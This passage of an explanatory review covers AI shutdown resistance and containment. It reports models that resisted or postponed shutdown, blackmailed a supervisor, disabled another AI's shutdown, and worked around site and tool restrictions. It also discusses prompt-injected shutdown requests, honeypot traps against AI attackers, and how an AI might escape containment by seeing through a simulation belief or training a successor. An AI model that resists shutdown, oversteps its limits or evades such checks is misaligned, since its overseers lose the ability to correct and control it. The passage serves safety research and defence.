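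When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) offered a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The models had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to let the machine shut down, and nobody had clearly told them which mattered more. The Google DeepMind researchers ran a similar test 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They counted a model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so looking at a file first counted as a failure.

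| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials each. All three models complied every time when the order to shut down came after they had finished their work. This is hard to explain if they valued survival for its own sake. In a small replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none with the clearer ones.

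Commenters on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post were less reassured. One pointed out that the original warning was clear, since someone taking a quiz who has agreed to give up his pen if asked would not normally hide it. The reply was that the model seemed to see the situation as more like an escape room, where an announcement that the game will end could be part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning often raised this possibility.

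Commenters disagreed more deeply about whether the explanation makes the behaviour less worrying. Another commenter argued that a model which avoids shutdown to complete its task is following the same reasoning that makes almost any goal dangerous. Explicit instructions can override that reasoning in one situation, the commenter said, but nobody can list every harmful thing that might help with a task. The other side replied that people who can set a model's priorities in plain language can put obedience first, and that a model that had acquired its own lasting goal would be much harder to control. Palisade's researchers agree that the resistance to shutdown comes largely from a drive to finish the task.

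Other experiments tried to remove the conflicting task. In a 2025 study from Anthropic, Claude read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. Most models resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the system replacing them would have the same aims.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports conflicting findings from later work. A Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left out such language and still saw models protect one another. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had a good history with.

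### Stopping during ordinary work

These scenarios were artificial, so *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) used recordings of ordinary programming work. It inserted a shutdown request partway through each recording and gave the recording to a model as if the model had done the work itself. It tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six kinds of request each inserted at ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature showing whether the request came from its authorised operator.

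Models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent in sessions recorded by real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent on any of the three sets.

Ambiguity explains some of the failures. In 18.5 per cent of the responses counted as non-compliant in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. When Kimi K3 received a warning about its computing budget that ended with an order to terminate, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." But 60.8 per cent of the failures in these sessions came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi confirmed the request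 but still postponed stopping because it had not submitted its work.

When models failed on the benchmarks, they usually carried on with the task, so testing only for open refusal would have missed most of the failures. The results also depended on when the request arrived. On one benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6 per cent near the beginning of a recording to 6.1 per cent near the end, when more of its responses included statements that the work was nearly done.

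Biyani and colleagues measured what a model does after it receives a request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The tests also covered only tasks that people had given the models, and a model with a harmful goal from training might behave differently. Two AI judges found the benchmark tests easy to recognise as tests, and the developers' sessions less so.

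### Getting past restrictions

An agent can also run into a restriction when nobody has asked it to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites and servers that it should not have taken. Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it obtained data on a website reserved for people with permission or a paid account, and it found an indirect way past the limits on its own browsing tool. In other cases it submitted a sensitive form or exploited a software flaw.

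Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

A blocked page is a much weaker signal than an order to shut down, and a person looking for information might also try another route. But overseers rely on such limits to convey their wishes when they are not present. An agent that obeys every explicit order to stop could still treat these limits as obstacles to its task, and the shutdown tests would not reveal this.

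### A button that anyone can press

Biyani and colleagues also sent their requests as plain text, with no signature or other way to check the sender, and models ignored genuine requests far more often. In a separate test, the researchers hid a shutdown request in files and query results that the models read while working. Here, stopping was the wrong response. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

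| Model | Genuine requests not followed, with signature check | Genuine requests not followed, no check | Planted requests obeyed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
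| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that best obeyed their operators were mostly also the easiest for a stranger to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 96 per cent of the genuine requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Claude Fable 5 stopped for only one planted request but ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to handling both kinds of request correctly.

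A planted request is a prompt injection that exploits corrigibility. Anyone who could get an obedient agent to read their text could halt it, as outsiders could once halt Claude with the published test string.

The signature check lets a model obey its operator without obeying everyone. It also makes the operator's key worth stealing, and someone without the key could not stop the agent in an emergency. The check also helps only if the model uses it. On Terminal-Bench 2, the model complained that the request looked suspicious in 38.6 per cent of the failures with the check available. Most of these failures were from Qwen, and the model had checked the signature in few of them.

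## Containing a system through its own weaknesses

If a system will not accept shutdown, its overseers might try to restrain it by exploiting one of its flaws. Casper assessed the nine Achilles heels he described and marked three as having potential for this purpose: corrigibility itself, a belief that the system is inside a simulation, and the traps for agents that act on proofs about themselves. He saw less use for the other six, which lead a system to make bad bets.

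### What the plan requires

Containment by exploit rests on five premises:

- The overseers know of a weakness that the system really has.
- They can bring about the situation that triggers it.
- The weakness survives when the system learns about itself or builds a successor.
- The failure leaves the system less dangerous.
- Outsiders cannot use the same weakness.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 33 per cent. Some of the premises also conflict. Overseers learn more about a weakness by testing it, but every test leaves records that the system or an outsider might read.

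Identifying a system's weaknesses is hard because the system may reason differently in different situations. Casper therefore advises overseers to assume little about a system's Achilles heels until they have tested it on the kinds of input it will receive in use. Overseers who plant a weakness know what it is, but further training may remove most of it, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

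The trigger must also reach the system, and a message won't reach one that has stopped reading its mail or copied itself to a computer the overseers don't know about. Some of the traps need more than a message. To run the two-box money pump, someone has to predict the system's choices, probably by running an up-to-date copy of it. Troll Bridge needs a troll who can read the system's reasoning and blow up the bridge. Casper thinks such trolls could keep a system from taking certain actions, but an overseer with that much access and power could probably just switch the system off.

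### Bets with a system that can cheat

A bad bet could help with containment if the system staked something it needed in order to do harm, such as money or computing power. But a bookmaker who won 9.1 per cent of the system's remaining money each round, as in the example of the rain tickets, would need 49 rounds to leave it with less than 1 per cent of what it started with. The system would have to keep betting and paying its losses throughout.

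Casper points out that nobody can expect an arbitrarily powerful agent to follow rules others impose on it. Newcomb's problem, for example, assumes that the player cannot steal the million dollars. Builders could reward the system for keeping to the rules of the bet, which he considers difficult but strictly simpler than giving it the right goals in general. But if builders could make a system obey rules it would benefit from breaking, they could choose more useful rules, such as one against leaving its own servers.

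His other objection is that offering the system a real reward could often achieve the same result. A system that would give up its computers to chase an infinite prize would presumably also give them up for a real one. The overseers would then not need the system to be deluded, though they would still face the usual limits of bribes.

Some of these failures could make a system more dangerous. In the procrastination trap, an unused store that began with 10 units of utility would hold about 10 million after 20 days, so the agent would have more and more reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Similarly, an agent that would pay any price to play the St Petersburg game has a reason to get as much money as it can.

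### Self-repair and successors

The literature on these weaknesses is public, and the progress from GPT-4's failures on Casper's dilemmas to the latest DTBench scores suggests that known flaws can fade.

A flawed decision rule can also lead an agent to replace that rule. In Casper's example, an agent that follows evidential decision theory will soon face a version of the banana problem with smoking instead of the banana. If someone first lets the agent rewrite its own code to follow causal decision theory, it will do so.

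A system could also escape control by training a successor that lacks the weakness. If the builders instilled the weakness through an unusual training procedure, the system may not repeat that procedure when it trains another system. A system that copies its own parameters also copies the weakness, so an exploit is more likely to work against a system that can only copy itself than against one that can design a replacement.

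Casper notes that these doubts about successors need not apply to corrigibility or simulation belief. A system that believed it was in a simulation would expect any successor to be in the same simulation, and would have reason to warn that successor.

### Believing in a simulation

A system that thinks it may be in a simulation has to consider that its simulators could switch it off and that it could not stop them. Casper compares this to believing in an off switch that the system cannot protect. To keep running, the system would avoid whatever it thought the simulators would disapprove of.

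How well this works depends on the system's goal. Suppose that a system assigns a 50 per cent chance to being in a simulation. If it cooperates with people, it will make a million paperclips either way. If it tries to take over the world, it will make a trillion paperclips if the world is real and none if it is simulated, because the simulators will stop it.

A system with an unbounded goal might value each paperclip at 1 unit. Its expected utilities are:

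Cooperating: 1,000,000

Taking over: 0.5 × 1,000,000,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000,000,000

The system takes over, because cooperating would be better only if it were more than 99.9999 per cent sure that it was in a simulation.

A system with a bounded goal might instead value n paperclips at n / (n + 10,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A million paperclips are then worth 0.99, and a trillion are worth almost exactly 1:

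Cooperating: 0.99

Taking over: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This system cooperates, and would do so as long as it gave the simulation a chance of at least 1 per cent.

Bounding a system's utility works only if cooperation brings the system close to the bound. If the formula were n / (n + 1,000,000,000), a million paperclips would be worth only about 0.001, and the system would take over even though its utility could never exceed 1. Casper, drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, therefore recommends "satiable" goals, which a system can almost completely achieve.

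With such a goal, the simulation belief may contribute little to deterring the system. Any 1 per cent risk that a takeover would fail would have the same effect, whether it came from simulators or from the army. The belief matters mainly when the system would otherwise be almost certain of winning.

The example also assumes that the system values simulated paperclips. If it cared only about real ones, nothing it did in a simulation would count, and it would choose as if the world were real. Cooperating would then be worth 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 and taking over would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it would take over.

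### Instilling the belief and keeping it

Casper thinks that an early AGI might reach this belief by itself. If it assumed that people would simulate many systems like it, or would never build one without simulating others first, it should conclude that most such systems are in simulations. Its teachers could encourage the idea by telling it that they had simulated its predecessors before building them. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a similar doctrine, Simulation Theology, and outlines experiments to test whether it makes models less deceptive. Jose and Stastny's experiment with synthetic documents suggests that persuading a model may not be enough.

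The belief may also fade. Suppose that a system starts with a 50 per cent credence and thinks any simulators would have a 10 per cent chance of stepping in each month. After a year with no sign of them, its credence should be down to 22 per cent. After 44 months it would be below 1 per cent, at which point the system with the bounded goal would stop cooperating. If it expected simulators to act only when it misbehaved, their silence would not be evidence against them, but the system could break a minor rule to see whether they stepped in.

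*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* responds to a plan reportedly suggested by senior people at AI companies, which is to train a system in a small simulation, release it into a larger one and repeat this until it can never be sure that it has reached the real world. It argues that a superintelligence would quickly find out, because reality is far more detailed than any simulation people could build. The real world also contains an explanation of how the system came to exist and much more computing power than the system needs to run. The system could also test its surroundings by making a brilliant stock trade and watching how the market responds. Its overseers could hardly fake a billion trades that reflected human intelligence, though they could fake a billion foolish ones.

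*Distinguishing test from training* suggests imagining the same plan from the inside. Slow, not very bright aliens have a copy of a person's mind and are putting it through a series of nested simulations. The reader has to work out how that person could tell when she had finally got out. The more intelligent she is compared with the aliens, the less likely their plan is to work.

A superintelligence might still wonder whether far more advanced beings were simulating the whole universe. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* argues that it would have no particular reason to think those beings cared about people. The simulators might equally object if it spared people. This is a serious problem for the whole idea, because the belief restrains a system only if the system also correctly understands what its simulators want. Casper's version, in which the simulators are human, avoids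 that problem but is the easiest for a superintelligence to see through.

### What the belief does to tests

Capable models in 2026 often suspected that they were in a test, so a mild form of the belief that they are in a simulation already exists without anyone trying to instil it. This suspicion may make models behave better, but it also makes their good behaviour weaker evidence of how they would act if they didn't suspect a test.

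Suppose that a system has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, that a safe system always passes a test, and that a dangerous one misbehaves in 80 per cent of the tests it mistakes for reality. If dangerous systems never recognise tests, a single pass lowers the chance that this system is dangerous from 50 to 17 per cent. If they recognise 90 per cent of tests and behave well in those, they pass 92 per cent of the time, and a single pass lowers the chance only to 48 per cent.

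Overseers who relied on simulation belief would therefore have trouble finding out what the system would do without it. They would need to know this because the belief might fail when the system first had a real opportunity to take over.

### Keeping a weakness secret

Keeping a weakness secret would stop outsiders from using it the way they could use the string that once halted Claude. Secrecy would also make it harder for the system to repair itself.

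Alexey Turchin hoped to use his unpublished "philosophical landmines" as a last defence. These are the puzzles from the discussion under *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, and he named well-known kinds, such as Buridan's ass and Pascal's mugging. Buridan's ass starves between two equally attractive piles of hay because it has no reason to choose either. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else.

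Turchin estimated that each landmine had a 0.1 per cent chance of working. If those chances were independent, a collection of 100 would work about 10 per cent of the time, but they probably wouldn't be, because a system that limited its time on any one puzzle could escape most of them. Turchin saw some comfort in the possibility that landmines would fail, because an AI that none of them could stop would be very stable and so more likely to keep its alignment.

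Secrecy also prevents outside experts from checking whether a landmine would work. Its inventor cannot safely test it on a commercial model either, since the conversation might end up in the training data of later models. Cryptographers avoid this problem by publishing their designs and keeping only the keys secret. The same method can work for a backdoor with a secret trigger, but not for a landmine, because revealing the puzzle reveals everything needed to use it.

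Turchin (2021) also tried the opposite approach in *Message to Any Future AI*, which he addressed to AI systems, above all hostile ones. He argued that exterminating humanity would not be in their interest. This argument does not depend on a flaw in its target, so it is no less effective if the target has read it in advance.

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, had AI agents attack networks that contained honeypots, which are fake services that defenders set up to attract attackers. The agents correctly identified 19 per cent of the honeypots when they had only the evidence they collected, and 97 per cent when their instructions explained the known signs of a decoy. They saw almost the same evidence in both cases, but at first they lacked the knowledge to interpret it. A model could also pick up that knowledge from published research.

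### Planted text against AI attackers

Defenders already exploit the weaknesses of other people's AI agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that surrounds a computer with decoys. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis plants instructions in the reply that either send the agent into an endless maze of fake folders or turn it against the attacker's own machine. Mantis succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no agent in the maze tried to turn back. Mantis is unlikely to derail harmless agents because it acts only after an agent has broken into a decoy.

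In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) protected all 11 of their test machines, mostly with false information rather than injected instructions. They predicted that the flaws they exploited would persist in future models, because language models have no built-in way to verify what they read.

Tests from October 2026 give this prediction mixed support. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that deceptive prompts reduced the success of AI attacks by up to 91 per cent and made each success 23 times as expensive. A 91 per cent reduction would by itself make each success about 11 times as expensive. If both figures come from the same test, each attempt must also have cost about twice as much.

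Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, had less success. Their system uses a fake entry point that changes its responses as an agent probes it, and eventually asks for the secret key that the agent uses to pay for its AI model. They tried it on eight attacking agents, each with two models and three runs per model. Overall, successful attacks on the real target fell from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. Grouping the runs by model shows large differences:

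| Attacking model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, AgentTrap | Keys captured by AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

The Claude models identified the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. This fits the pattern that attacks work less well as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker. But the two agents that gave up their keys ran only on DeepSeek models, so the agents' design may explain part of the difference. Another agent was safe whether or not the attack fooled its model, because the tools it used for attacks had no access to the key.

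*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) presents traps that work without planted instructions, which developers increasingly train models to resist. The traps are fake services that hold things an attacker wants, such as passwords, and release them only after the agent has filled in a form or written a short record. Models have recognisable writing styles, so the defender can infer from this text which model is behind the attack. On two of the traps, the method identified the right model out of 15 at least 90 per cent of the time. Agents told to hide their identity gave false names, but their writing still contained useful clues. These traps rely on the agent pursuing its goal, which a more capable agent would still do, although it might learn to disguise its style.

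### Using a weakness to trigger ordinary containment

The defence with the best results against a strong model needs the attacker to reveal itself only once. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had AI agents study the code of a web application and plan decoys for it, such as fake pages and passwords. If a visitor uses a fake password, touches another decoy or attacks a spot that the agents had marked as risky, a program sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attacker can break into the copy without harming the real application.

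Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real applications without this defence and 5 of 40 with it, even though it was instructed to be suspicious of convenient shortcuts. Roh and colleagues had developed the decoys on this model and these tasks, so they also tested ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX succeeded 20 times out of 40 without the decoys and never with them, though only 31 of the runs with decoys were valid. On 20 new applications, its successes fell from 15 to none.

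The defence did not make ARTEX less capable. In about half of the defended runs, its attack worked on the copy instead of the original. It also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 runs, including five in which it had correctly labelled another item as a decoy.

Overseers could use decoys in the same way on their own systems. If an agent inside a company took a planted password, it would reveal that it was going where it shouldn't, and the overseers could then cut off its access by ordinary means. The weakness would only have to expose the agent, not stop it. This avoids the hardest premise, that the failure itself leaves the system less dangerous, but it requires overseers who still control the environment the agent runs in.

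Any request that arrives before the agent reveals itself still goes to the real application, and one successful request may be enough. In the experiment, the defence could attribute every request to the right attacker, but in real use, an attacker that changed its identity would be treated as an unknown visitor.
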